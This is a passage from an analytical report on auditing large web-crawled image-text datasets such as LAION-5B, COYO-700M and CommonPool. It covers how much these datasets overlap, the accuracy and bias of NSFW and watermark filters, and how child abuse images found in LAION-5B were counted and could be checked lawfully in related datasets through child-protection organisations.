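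In this pool, hashing found about ten times as many repeats within sources as between them. It also missed many edited copies, since SSCD removed 5.22 million images, more than twice the 1.94 million removed by the second round of hashing. The SSCD figure may include copies within sources as well as between them, so the two figures can't be added to get the overlap between sources.

The counts do not measure how much the original datasets overlap, mainly because Aubin and colleagues had already discarded about 97% of LAION and COYO based on size and visual appeal. If LAION had a large copy of a photograph and COYO had only a thumbnail, the size rule would have removed the thumbnail, and the shared photograph would not appear in the count.

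The published figures also combine all nine sources. Some of the 1.94 million duplicates could be Flickr photographs in both Common-Catalog and Megalith, neither of which came from Common Crawl. And the figure counts the copies removed, so a picture in three sources would count twice.

The figures imply that at most 1.94 million images in the filtered pool were in both LAION and COYO and matched by link or hash. COYO still had 18.5 million images in the finished dataset, so it had at least that many when the comparison took place. The matches with LAION therefore made up at most about 10% of COYO's images in the pool. Counting edited copies would raise that share, and it could be quite different for the small or plain images that the filters had removed. Even so, this limit is a reason not to assume that two datasets from the same archive are largely the same.

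### The claim that CommonPool and LAION-5B overlap

Several papers state that CommonPool and LAION-5B overlap substantially. Hong and colleagues attribute this claim to CommonPool's curators, citing a discussion on the project's GitHub page. The discussion began when a user asked, "Is there overlap between common-pool and laion-5B?" Ecosyste.ms lists the question as closed after a single comment. Hong and colleagues say the datasets overlap because they share a source, but they do not give the number of shared items.

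Lee and colleagues repeat the claim and cite the paper that introduced LAION-5B. That paper came out in 2022, before CommonPool existed, so it can't contain a count of the items the two datasets share. Gadre and colleagues, who built CommonPool, compare it with LAION's data by training models, which doesn't count shared items either. There appears to be no published count. The claim therefore has much less support than the number of papers repeating it might suggest. It seems to rest on one short exchange and on both datasets having come from Common Crawl.

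The published figures for CommonPool's construction allow a rough estimate of its overlap with LAION-5B. The table shows the steps a typical LAION-5B pair would have had to pass to enter CommonPool.

| Step | Estimated share that passes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The pair is among CommonPool's candidates | 100% | Assumption: both teams extracted the same link and caption |
| The team tries to download it | 45% | 40 of 88 billion candidates, in random order |
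| The download succeeds | 90% | Assumption based on dead LAION links in 2023 |
| It passes the safety filters and the removal of test images | 78% | 13.1 of 16.8 billion downloaded pairs |
| The final random draw includes it | 98% | 12.8 of 13.1 billion pairs |
| All steps | 31% | Product of the shares above |

On these assumptions, about 1.8 billion of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion pairs are also in CommonPool. That is a substantial overlap, but most LAION-5B pairs are still missing from CommonPool. The shared pairs make up about 14% of CommonPool, so an audit of LAION-5B would have covered only that share of it.

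The download rate is the weakest part of the estimate. The 90% figure is based on *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023), which reports that about 10% of LAION links were dead. For CommonPool as a whole, only 42% of download attempts succeeded. The rate for LAION's links should have been higher, because they had all worked when LAION's team collected them in 2021 or 2022, whereas some of CommonPool's candidates dated from 2014. If LAION's rate was also 42%, the overlap would fall to about 15% of LAION-5B and 7% of CommonPool.

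The safety filters could also have removed a different share of LAION's pairs than of CommonPool's. CommonPool's filters targeted explicit images, so explicit images in LAION-5B are less likely than others to be in CommonPool, and the 31% figure is unreliable for them.

CommonPool may contain more of LAION's pictures than of its exact image-caption pairs. A link with several different captions appeared several times among the candidates, and the team chose independently whether to try downloading each pair. The chance that the team tried a link at least once was 45% with one caption, 70% with two and 84% with three. Copies of the picture at other addresses raise its chances further. Someone who can't find a LAION pair in CommonPool should therefore search for the link alone and, if possible, for the picture.

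The overlap would be fairly easy to measure directly. An analyst could draw 1,000 random links from LAION-5B and look them up in CommonPool's table. This would estimate the share of matching links to within about three percentage points. Storing each of CommonPool's links as an 8-byte hash would take about 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The analyst would not have to download any images, so there would be no risk of downloading illegal ones.

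### Similar datasets may share few images

Gadre and colleagues found that models trained on CommonPool and LAION performed similarly when the data was selected by the same rule. They applied the selection rule for LAION's English subset to CommonPool, then trained one model on 130 million of the resulting pairs and another on the same number from LAION. The CommonPool model correctly classified 55.3% of the images in ImageNet, and the LAION model 55.7%. On a wider set of tests, the CommonPool model had a slightly higher average score, 0.501 against 0.489.

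The similar performance of models trained on the two sources suggests that the sources are about equally useful for training, but it doesn't show that they contain the same pictures. Models trained on two random halves of a large dataset would also perform about equally well, even if the halves had no images in common.

Datasets that share images can give very different results. A model trained on an unfiltered pool of 1.28 billion CommonPool pairs reached 45.9% on ImageNet, while a model trained at the same scale on 140 million pairs selected from that pool reached 63.1%. The datasets differed only in the pairs the filters removed, so removing those pairs caused the difference in accuracy.

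In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He trained a neural network to identify whether an image came from YFCC100M, Conceptual-12M or DataComp-1B. The network was right for 84.7% of images it had not seen in training, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Each dataset evidently has a recognisable mix of subjects, styles or image processing. Some of the differences may reflect where the images were collected, since YFCC100M came from Flickr and DataComp-1B from Common Crawl.

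In a control experiment, Liu and He drew three random sets with no images in common from a single dataset. The network did no better than chance at identifying which set new images came from. A failure to tell two datasets apart therefore does not show whether they share any images.

A classifier's success at telling two datasets apart doesn't rule out a large overlap either. Every image in DataComp-1B is also in CommonPool. Suppose a classifier receives equal numbers of images from the two datasets and attributes an image to DataComp-1B whenever that dataset contains it. It would be wrong only for the 11% of CommonPool images that are also in DataComp-1B, so its overall accuracy would be about 95%.

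## Checking the filters that related datasets have in common

Two datasets built with the same filter can be missing the same kinds of content even if the files they kept are different. Comparing links or hashes won't reveal this, so an analyst has to compare the filters themselves.

### CommonPool's NSFW classifier

For CommonPool, Gadre and colleagues slightly altered LAION's NSFW classifier and retrained it on the same 682,000 images. Schuhmann and colleagues had divided these into five categories: "porn", "hentai" (explicit drawings in a Japanese style), "sexy", "drawing" and "neutral". About 274,000 images were in the first three categories, which counted as NSFW.

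Both versions take a picture's CLIP embedding as input rather than the picture itself, so both could fail when CLIP gives an explicit picture nearly the same embedding as a harmless one. They also share any gaps in the training images.

The retrained classifier was right about 97.4% of the images in LAION's hand-labelled test set, compared with 96.1% for the original. An error rate of 2.6% would mean about 330 million mistakes in CommonPool's 12.8 billion images. That figure includes both explicit images the classifier missed and harmless ones it flagged, so it is not an estimate of how many explicit images are in CommonPool.

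Gadre and colleagues also compared the classifier with Google's SafeSearch, a commercial detector, on 40,000 random images. At their threshold of 0.1, the classifier flagged 14.4% of the images and SafeSearch flagged 3.5%. The paper's appendix reports a "false positive rate" of 3.6% relative to Google, which doesn't fit these figures. The classifier alone must have flagged at least 10.9% of the images, so the false positive rate in the usual sense would be above 11%.

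The appendix also lists two "true positives" from a manual review. These are most likely explicit images that SafeSearch flagged and the classifier missed, since the number rises to three at a looser threshold. If so, the result scales to

12.8 billion × 2 / 40,000 = 640,000

explicit images in CommonPool. With only two cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80,000 to 2.3 million. The true number could be higher still, because this comparison would not reveal images that both detectors missed.

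The caption filter also let some sexually explicit captions through. Gadre and colleagues noticed that Detoxify struggled with multilingual text, acronyms and innuendo. Rachel Hong, who also led the privacy audit of CommonPool, and three co-authors looked for such failures in *Who's in and who's out?*. They used a service from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to check about 400,000 pairs from CommonPool, and found 4,104 that came from websites categorised as NSFW. Of these pairs, 211 had sexually explicit captions.

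That scales to about 6.8 million pairs in CommonPool. The estimate is rough because pairs from the same website tend to be alike. It covers only English captions from websites that Cloudflare had categorised as NSFW. The team did not look at the images, so some of these captions may accompany harmless pictures.

### Independent tests of LAION's classifier

Outside researchers have tested LAION's original classifier more thoroughly than CommonPool's version. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, collected images from LAION-5B by searching for unsafe keywords and labelled them by hand. They scored each detector by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged images that really are unsafe:

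F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

LAION's classifier scored 0.783 on sexual images, compared with 0.833 for the safety filter supplied with Stable Diffusion and 0.866 for GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images. The keyword searches probably produced more borderline cases than a random sample would have, and the people who labelled them agreed only moderately, so even a very good detector would have scored below 1. The LAION classifier's score fell to 0.678 on AI-generated pictures, so it may do worse on newer crawls, which contain more of them.

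LAION's classifier covers only two of the eleven kinds of unsafe image that Qu and colleagues tested: sexual content and harassment. It was not built to detect violence, self-harm or hateful symbols. Someone who finds violent photographs in LAION-5B should therefore expect to find others in CommonPool, because its only safety filter for images was the retrained version of this classifier.

The classifier also flags harmless images, and it flags those of women more often than those of men. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, ran it at a threshold of 0.7 on two collections of safe photographs. It flagged 18.5% of the images of women and 0.7% of the images of men in one collection, and 5.1% and 0.8% in the other. They also mapped which parts of a picture affected the result, and found that women's faces often mattered more than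 bare skin.

These errors would not have removed any images from LAION-5B itself, because LAION let users choose whether to apply the classifier. But anyone who uses it to clean LAION-5B probably removes many ordinary pictures of women, and CommonPool's builders may have done the same with their retrained version. Leu and colleagues did not measure how many explicit images the classifier missed, so we can't tell from their study whether a dataset filtered with it is safe.

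Other projects can inherit these problems without using any LAION images. NVIDIA's software for preparing training data includes an NSFW classifier, and its documentation page, *image.classifiers.nsfw*, refers users to LAION's classifier for details. A company could collect new images, filter them with this tool, and miss the same kinds of NSFW images that LAION's users miss.

### What selection by CLIP score keeps and removes

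LAION-400M, LAION-5B and DataComp-1B all consist of image-text pairs selected by CLIP score. The cutoff that keeps the top 30% of CommonPool is 0.281 with the smaller of two CLIP versions, almost the same as LAION-5B's 0.28 for English captions. The datasets could therefore have similar biases even in the parts they don't share.

Hong's team measured the effect of this selection on the small version of CommonPool. They kept the 30% of its 12.8 million pairs with the highest scores and compared pass rates, the share of each group that was kept. To identify the groups, they searched captions for identity terms, detected the language of captions, looked up websites, and ran Amazon's Rekognition service on a sample of faces.

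Among about 11,000 single-face images, those that Rekognition labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% afterwards. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity terms. English captions passed 48% of the time, so their share of the dataset rose from about 36% to 57%. Stock photo websites had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 percentage points above the next.

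The language result is unsurprising, since CLIP learned mainly from English captions. The other differences are harder to explain. Rekognition makes mistakes, and some groups may appear more often on websites with poor alt text, and even an unbiased filter would remove images with poor alt text. As Hong's team acknowledge, the study shows what the filter did to this dataset but not that a person's gender or identity caused a lower score.

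Some of the stock photos were thumbnails without watermarks, and the team suspects that someone scraped them without a licence. An auditor who finds many such pictures in one CLIP-filtered dataset should look for them in the others.

### Hateful and sexual content in two LAION datasets

The early audits of LAION's data compared a filter's labels with what people found when they looked at the data themselves. In 2021, Birhane and colleagues typed harmless words into a search tool for LAION-400M and got pornographic pictures. To check whether the search tool had caused this, they searched the dataset's table and found 34,516 rows with captions containing "Desi", a term for people of South Asian origin. In 34.1% of these rows, the caption or link contained a word from a short list that included "porn", "sex" and "hot". The share was 28.2% for "Latina" and 16.4% for "Nun".

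LAION's own tags mostly disagreed with the word list. Of the 11,782 "Desi" rows with a listed word, 164 were tagged as NSFW, 2,291 as unsure, and the rest as unlikely to be explicit. This disagreement was a good reason to distrust the tags, but it doesn't give their error rate, because "hot" and "adult" have many innocent uses. If the test also counted letters inside longer words, "hot" would have matched every "photo".

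A later audit was much larger. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, took 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. They ran them through pysentimiento, a program that scores text from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. Their measure, the Hate Content Rate, is the percentage of captions with any of the three scores above a threshold:

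Hate Content Rate = 100 × captions above the threshold / captions tested

At a threshold of 0.5, the rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en. The paper reports an increase of 12.26%, which is cautious because it compares the top of the first confidence interval with the bottom of the second. Comparing the two rates directly gives an increase of about 15%, or 46 more flagged captions per 100,000.

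The paper treats the difference as evidence that hateful content increases with scale, but two datasets are too few to show that size was the cause. LAION had also lowered its CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28, and Birhane and colleagues suggest that the larger crawl may have reached worse parts of the web. They did not test either explanation.

These results are also a reason not to use one dataset's rate to predict another's. Even the top of the interval for LAION-400M would have predicted only 7.1 million flagged captions in LAION-2B-en, whereas the direct estimate was 7.9 to 8.6 million. The prediction did have the right order of magnitude, so a known rate can help an auditor plan how large a sample to take from a related dataset, as long as the auditor then measures the rate there.

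A text classifier can compare the wording of millions of captions with little compute. But it can't detect a harmful picture with a bland caption, and it can misclassify strong opinions as hate. Pysentimiento gave a hate score of 0.902 to a political headline about government spending on illegal immigrants.

Conversely, image filters can miss hateful captions. In LAION-2B-en, hateful captions were about 26 times as common beside images that LAION's classifier scored at 0.5 or above as beside other images. But the classifier flagged so few images that removing them all would leave roughly two-thirds of the hateful captions in place.

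Following earlier research on captions, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used over 276 million bounding boxes to mark the people in images throughout the dataset in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They found that men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared disproportionately with crime-related and negative content. A simple linear model based on how often words and genders occurred together predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

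*Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) found that LAION-2B-en and LAION-2B-multi, the parts of LAION-5B with English and non-English captions, had very similar demographic make-up. This similarity would be expected if a common source or selection method had shaped both parts, but it doesn't show which one did.

### Watermark scores that users take on trust

LAION-5B includes a score for each image that estimates the probability that it has a watermark, which photographers and agencies often add to assert ownership. A team can avoid such pictures by dropping every row with a score above 0.5, and anyone who builds on the filtered dataset inherits that cutoff.

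Lee and colleagues checked the scores by looking at 1,308 random images from LAION-5B and found watermarks on 176 (13.5%). At a threshold of 0.5, the scores had a recall of 51% and a precision of 34%. These figures imply that the filter would remove about 264 images, 90 with watermarks and 174 without. About 8% of the remaining images would still have a watermark. A dataset described as "filtered for watermarks" could therefore still have more than half the original's share of watermarked images.

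Other detectors also did badly on web images. A version of YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, had a recall of 96% on a standard watermark test but only 52% on images from CommonPool. Good results on a standard test are therefore weak evidence that a detector works on a web crawl. The same caution applies to nudity detectors. *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (2023) reports that LAION's safety checker scored about 0.8 overall on one collection and 0.97 on another.

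### NudeNet and contaminated training data

A filter's training images can be illegal. NudeNet is both a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography websites, and a nudity detector trained on them. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that the collection contained nearly 680 images that the charity knew or suspected to be abusive images of minors. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* also covered the finding.

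More than 120 of the images showed identified or known victims. The charity did not search for abuse images that were new to it, so the true number may be higher. The dataset had been on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing website for researchers, since June 2019. The images the charity identified became unavailable there after it sent a removal notice.

The charity found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works reviewed, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier. A laboratory that downloaded the dataset may still have illegal files on its computers, while one that downloaded only the classifier has no copies of the images but relies on a tool built from them.

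The contamination does not show that the detector misses abuse images. If its makers labelled those pictures as explicit, it may have learned to flag similar ones. There are other reasons to doubt its accuracy. NudeNet had the lowest F1 score for sexual content (0.650) of all the detectors Qu and colleagues tested on LAION-5B images. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports that a nudity detector missed 24.8% of cases on a selection of LAION images.

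LAION also drew most of its classifier's training images from the web, so anyone who plans to download and reuse them should first have an authorised organisation check them for known abuse material.

### When a finding does not carry over

Related datasets can differ greatly in what their builders removed, even when some of the tools were the same.

| Dataset | Explicit images | Captions | CLIP selection |
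|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | Tagged and kept | Short captions removed | 0.3 |
| LAION-5B | Scored and kept | Short captions removed | 0.28 or 0.26 |
| COYO-700M | Removed above 0.5 on either of two other classifiers | Profanities removed | None |
| CommonPool | Removed above 0.1 on the retrained LAION classifier | Removed above 0.1 on Detoxify | None |
| DataComp-1B | As CommonPool | As CommonPool, then English only | Top 30% |

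Most of the openly pornographic pictures in LAION-5B would probably have failed CommonPool's filter, so their frequency in LAION-5B is a poor guide to their frequency in CommonPool. Only those with very low NSFW scores are relevant. The rates of hateful content in LAION's captions can't be applied to CommonPool either, because its builders ran a toxicity filter on captions.

A filter designed for another purpose can also make a derived dataset cleaner. Of the 211 explicit captions that Hong's team found in CommonPool, only 11, or 5%, passed the CLIP filter, compared with 30% of all pairs. This may be because many explicit captions are lists of search terms that describe their pictures poorly. DataComp-1B used a similar cutoff, so it probably has a lower rate of explicit captions than CommonPool. The effect on images may be much weaker, since 25% of pairs from the NSFW websites passed.

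Different classifiers also make different errors. LAION's classifier wrongly flagged 18.5% of women in one set of photographs, while another classifier that Leu and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 1.2% of women in the same set. Before applying a finding about a filter to another dataset, an auditor should confirm that the dataset's builders used the same classifier, and check what threshold they set and whether they removed the flagged images or only labelled them.

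### How to check an inherited filter

The builders' paper should name the filter and its training data, but later descriptions may differ. Schuhmann and colleagues report that LAION's classifier was trained on 682,000 images from LAION-400M and other sources, while Leu and colleagues report about 242,000 from LAION-5B. Such a difference may mean that two versions exist, so an auditor should try to settle it by checking the code or asking the builders.

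The next step is to get NSFW scores for the dataset. The CommonPool release omits them but includes the CLIP embeddings that LAION's classifier takes as input, so an auditor can run the public classifier without downloading any images. The scores will differ somewhat from those of the retrained version, but the auditor can still use them to find borderline rows, whose captions and websites may show what kind of material got through.

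To estimate recall, someone has to examine items the filter let through. A simple random sample is inefficient when misses are rare. If one image in 20,000 is explicit, as the comparison with SafeSearch suggests for CommonPool, a sample of 1,000 has a 95% chance of containing none. It is better to sample more heavily from images just below the threshold and from websites known for explicit material, then weight the results to match the whole dataset. If the images may include CSAM, the auditor should leave the viewing to an organisation legally allowed to do it.

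A second filter can help if it is independent of the first. Suppose filter A finds 900 explicit images, filter B finds 800, and 720 are in both sets. A found 720 of B's 800, which suggests a recall of 90% and a total of 1,000 explicit images. But if both filters miss another 500 images of one kind, the true total is 1,500 and A's recall is 60%, although the calculation still gives 90%. Two classifiers trained partly on LAION's data could easily produce this error, so the second filter should be trained on different images and, if possible, not use CLIP. One option is a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4V, which cost about $20 per thousand images when Qu and colleagues tested it. That was too expensive for billions of images but affordable for a sample.

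The auditor should also run the filter on safe pictures of different groups of people, and check captions separately from images. If the auditor finds a kind of picture that the filter misses, they can use the CLIP embedding of a legal example to search for similar pictures in every dataset that used the filter. The search should include images with low filter scores, since the filter would have passed those.

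## Carrying a finding of illegal images from one dataset to another

Auditors who find a private photograph or a hateful caption can usually look at it, search for copies and show it to colleagues, but most are not allowed to do any of this with child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They depend on hash lists kept by a few child-protection organisations, and on staff there who have permission to view the images. This makes it hard to judge what a finding in one dataset implies about another. The best-documented case is LAION-5B.

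### Thiel's study of LAION-5B

People had suggested that LAION-5B might contain child sexual abuse material (CSAM) well before anyone measured it. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) describes how a user reported one row of the dataset in August 2022 to Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models. A LAION engineer answered seven months later that the link was dead and that the row had been removed because of its caption. When the AI researcher Alex Champandard raised the matter publicly, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist replied that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and had found none.

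David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies the misuse of technology, began a systematic search in about September 2023. He combined perceptual hashes, exact hashes, a search for similar images and a machine-learning classifier (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*).

The main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes a perceptual hash of an image and compares it with hashes of known abuse images. Thiel explained the procedure to Hendrix (2023) in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team sent PhotoDNA only links, and the service fetched the images and reported any matches. The team then passed the matching links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could lawfully open them and reject false matches. Thiel also used the embeddings of confirmed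 images to search the dataset for similar ones, which were then checked with PhotoDNA.

A hash list covers only images that somebody has already found, so the team also used a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to estimate whether unfamiliar images showed abuse. The team ran the classifier in a temporary cloud environment, and the Canadian centre received the most likely cases. Finally, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of such material in the United States, gave the team access to its exact hashes.

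PhotoDNA accepted five links per second by default. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken about 37 years, so the team concentrated on the images it considered most likely to be illegal. Its count therefore covers only what it found where it searched and, unlike a count from a random sample, can't be scaled up to the whole dataset.

The team found 3,226 suspected items, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, or 31%. The 404 Media article also says that third parties confirmed at least 2,000 entries, but the lower figure is better supported. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) says the experts validated a third of the suspected items, and LAION also uses 1,008. The other 2,218 items may still be illegal. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child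 Abuse* says the Canadian centre confirmed matches "where possible", and Thiel told Hendrix that its staff could not always judge a person's age.

Thiel calls the count a significant undercount. Hash lists are incomplete, classifiers miss images, and the team had no copy of the pictures as LAION first saw them. About 30% of the links it checked were already dead. If the dead links had led to abuse images as often as the live ones did, the total would be about 43% higher. Thiel thought the true number could be two to five times what the team found, but called this a gut feeling.

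### The withdrawal

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the study. LAION (2023) called this a temporary precaution and said that data protection law required immediate deletion of the illegal data. It also urged people with copies of LAION-5B to delete them or remove the suspect links themselves. LAION later complained that it had learned of the study from a journalist one day before publication, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. The researchers had reported the links to NCMEC and the Canadian centre, but neither organisation controlled the dataset.

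LAION also withdrew LAION-400M. Thiel's team had scanned only LAION-5B, so other public datasets could also contain abuse images (Fortune, 2023). Withdrawing LAION-400M was reasonable because it came from the same archive as LAION-5B and was built with similar methods, but the withdrawal is not evidence that anyone had found abuse images in it. LAION's later account gives no count of matches for LAION-400M.

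### What LAION found with the hash lists

LAION spent the first half of 2024 comparing LAION-5B with hash lists from the Canadian centre, the Internet Watch Foundation (a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the web) and Thiel. It could do this without opening any links because it had computed exact hashes for the dataset in early 2023, after researchers showed that an attacker could corrupt a dataset by replacing the files behind its links.

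LAION (2024) published the number of matches for each list and each part of the dataset:

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching links | English captions | Other languages | No clear language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 | 459 | 390 | 280 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 | 788 | 487 | 439 |

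The two child-protection organisations supplied 16.2 million hashes in total. The matches in the table add up to 2,861, but LAION counted 2,236 distinct links because some matched more than one list. It says these include all 1,008 links from Thiel's study.

The result depended heavily on the hash list. If LAION had used only the Internet Watch Foundation's 2.2 million hashes, it would have found 18 links, fewer than 1% of the eventual total. The Canadian list was longer, but it also produced about ten times as many matches per hash. LAION does not explain the difference. A team's claim to have checked a dataset against known abuse material is therefore hard to interpret unless the team names the list and its date.

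The foundation also supplied hashes of web addresses, and only one matched. Finding none of the reported links in a dataset is therefore weak evidence that the dataset doesn't include the reported images, since the same images may be at other addresses.

All three parts of LAION-5B contained matches, so a dataset derived from any of them could have inherited some. Suppose that before LAION's revision, a team had kept a random one in 45 of the English rows, roughly MONET's share. The English part had between 788 and 1,257 distinct matching links, depending on how much the lists overlapped, so the team would have kept about 18 to 28 of them. MONET's builders avoided these particular links by keeping only LAION rows that were also in Re-LAION-5B.

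LAION released that revision on 30 August 2024. Besides the 2,236 links, LAION removed about 65 million rows from one version and 176 million from a stricter one, using NSFW scores and, at least for the first, words in the captions. Most of these rows presumably linked to legal images, so a row's absence from Re-LAION is no evidence that its image was illegal. Comparing the old and new tables is still useful for cleaning derived datasets.

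### Testing LAION's upper bound

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound. Some passages limit this bound to material known to its two partner organisations in July 2024, while others apply it to all links to suspected CSAM in LAION-5B. The second claim is much stronger, and LAION's own figures are good evidence against it.

The Canadian and British lists together matched at most 1,129 + 18 = 1,147 distinct links. The rest of the 2,236 must have matched only Stanford's hashes:

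2,236 − 1,147 = 1,089

Stanford therefore found at least 1,089 links, or 49% of the total, only by searching in other ways. The true number would be slightly higher if any links were on both of the other lists.

Several explanations are possible. PhotoDNA can recognise resized copies that an exact hash misses. Thiel's team also used NCMEC's hashes and searched for images not yet on the lists. Some of the 1,089 images may also be legal, since Stanford's list probably included suspected items that nobody had confirmed.

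That last explanation can't account for all 1,089 if Stanford's hashes covered the 1,008 validated items, which would leave 706 of its 1,714 matches unconfirmed. Even if all 706 were legal and were among the 1,089, LAION would still have missed 383 validated images with the other two lists. The Canadian centre had probably confirmed many of these itself, but its staff can recognise an altered copy that an exact hash misses.

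Nobody has searched the rest of LAION-5B as thoroughly as Thiel searched the part he selected, so it could contain more altered copies and unlisted images. LAION's number is an upper bound on how many of the matched links lead to illegal images, not on how many such links are in the whole dataset.

Stanford's list contains another sign of missed images. LAION received 3,114 hashes from Thiel, and at least 1,400 of them matched nothing. That total is close to Thiel's 3,226 suspected items, so most of the hashes probably came from images he reached through LAION-5B's own links. Some may have failed to match because a website saved the picture again between LAION's hashing in early 2023 and Thiel's search that autumn, which would have changed the exact hash. LAION doesn't say where the unmatched hashes came from, so some may belong to images from other sources. Its broader filter may also have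 removed many of the rows for these images.

LAION also subtracts Thiel's 1,008 from 2,236 and infers that about 1,228 of the matched links were dead. It reasons that Thiel used the same Canadian data and would have found the other links if they had been live. But Thiel checked only part of the dataset, and 1,008 is the number of items that experts validated, not the number of live links. Child-protection organisations work to get such images taken down, so some of the 1,228 links were probably dead, but the number can't be worked out by subtraction.

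### How large the total might be

LAION has a better argument against very large estimates. The two organisations had collected 16.2 million hashes over many years, but LAION found fewer than 2,300 matches even with Stanford's help. If LAION-5B had contained hundreds of thousands of widely circulated abuse images, many more should have matched. LAION concludes that the number is roughly one to two thousand and that its results refute estimates of many thousands.

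We can make a rough check with the same method as for two independent filters. The Canadian and British lists matched up to 1,147 links and Stanford's matched 1,714, with up to 625 in common. If the two groups of matches were independent, the estimated total would be

1,147 × 1,714 / 625 ≈ 3,100.

The groups were not really independent, because Thiel also relied on the Canadian centre. Both searches therefore probably missed some of the same images, which would make the estimate too low. Unconfirmed items on Stanford's list could make it too high. The calculation also leaves out images that were on none of the lists, and those at links that had stopped working before LAION computed its hashes.

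The estimate is above LAION's supposed maximum but supports its view that the total is probably in the low thousands, at least for images these methods could detect. Thiel guessed that there were two to five times as many, which would mean about 2,000 to 5,000 if he was multiplying the 1,008 validated items, or 6,500 to 16,000 if he was multiplying the 3,226 suspected ones. The lower range better fits his comment that the problem was "not massively bigger" than what he had detected.

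Even 3,000 images out of 5.85 billion would be only about one in two million. A random sample of 10,000 images would have about a 99.5% chance of containing none, so an ordinary spot check of a related dataset would almost certainly miss a problem on this scale.

### Whether CommonPool contains the same images

On the day Stanford published its study, the GitHub user ahundt (2023) asked the DataComp team in *Remove CSAM, if present* what it had done about the problem. The question was reasonable because CommonPool came from the same archive as LAION-5B and was much larger.

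Ludwig Schmidt replied for the team. He noted that Thiel had used one of LAION's NSFW classifiers to find the images, and that the DataComp team, unlike LAION, had removed NSFW content. He wrote that, to the best of the team's knowledge, the images were therefore not in DataComp. He promised to look into it further and invited suggestions.

In January 2024, ahundt objected that this only repeated what the team had done before the discovery. Multiplying the filter's published error rate by the size of the dataset gave a very large number of possible mistakes, and the team had not checked the data as thoroughly as Stanford had. The issue was still open in December 2024. The discussion contains no report of a comparison with a hash list and does not show whether the promised review took place.

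The team's reply gives a good reason to expect far fewer of these images in CommonPool than in LAION-5B. LAION's later work supports that reason, because its classifier had rated most of the matched images as unsafe, including matches from the Canadian list, which LAION had compared with the whole dataset. Thiel's decision to start with images the classifier had flagged therefore can't fully explain the pattern.

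But a filter that removes most such images may still miss some, and CommonPool's classifier was trained on the same images as LAION's. Thiel sent LAION the hashes of 92 images with lower scores, and LAION does not say whether any would have passed a stricter filter like CommonPool's. *Who's in and who's out?* also found that other sexually explicit content had passed CommonPool's filters.

The earlier estimates of how many LAION-5B pairs the DataComp team tried to download (45%) and how many of those downloads worked (90%) give a sense of the scale. Applied to LAION's 2,236 links, these rates give

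2,236 × 0.45 × 0.90 ≈ 900

links that reached CommonPool's safety filters. If the filters missed 1% of them, about 9 would remain, and if they missed 10%, about 90. Nobody has published the filters' recall for this material. The number reaching the filters was probably lower, because abuse images tend to disappear from the web faster than others.

The calculation covers only the images LAION matched. By the same estimates, about 86% of CommonPool's pairs are not in LAION-5B, and some could link to abuse images that no search of LAION-5B would find. Schmidt's reply was about "the CSAM images in question", so even if he was right about all of them, CommonPool could contain others.

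The objection is also limited, because ahundt did not identify any abuse images and we can't use the filter's error rate to estimate how many are present. The filter's mistakes include harmless images that it flagged and adult pornography that it missed. It remains uncertain whether CommonPool contains abuse images. The DataComp team's filtering probably makes their rate lower than in LAION-5B, but a comparison with hash lists would be much better evidence.

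The same is true of COYO-700M. Its NSFW filters should have reduced the number of abuse images, but its builders documented no comparison with lists of known material.

### How a lawful check works

Someone who suspects that a second dataset contains the same images should not download it to check. The table of links, captions and hashes is the safest material to use, though even using that is legally uncertain. They can send the dataset's name and version to an organisation such as the Canadian centre and ask how to arrange a comparison. The centre also runs Project Arachnid, a system that searches the web for known abuse images and sends removal notices to the companies that host them.

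The simplest way to check CommonPool would be for LAION or one of its partners to search its table for the 2,236 links, without fetching any images. A match would show that CommonPool contained the same link, but not necessarily that the DataComp team had downloaded the same picture from it. If a link didn't match, the image could still be in CommonPool under another address.

Comparing hashes would find copies at other addresses, but only if the hashes are of the same type. LAION matched MD5 and SHA1 hashes, while CommonPool has SHA256 hashes and COYO-700M has a perceptual hash different from PhotoDNA's. A child-protection organisation that lawfully holds the original images could compute the missing types and search the published tables. For COYO-700M, this could also find resized or recompressed copies.

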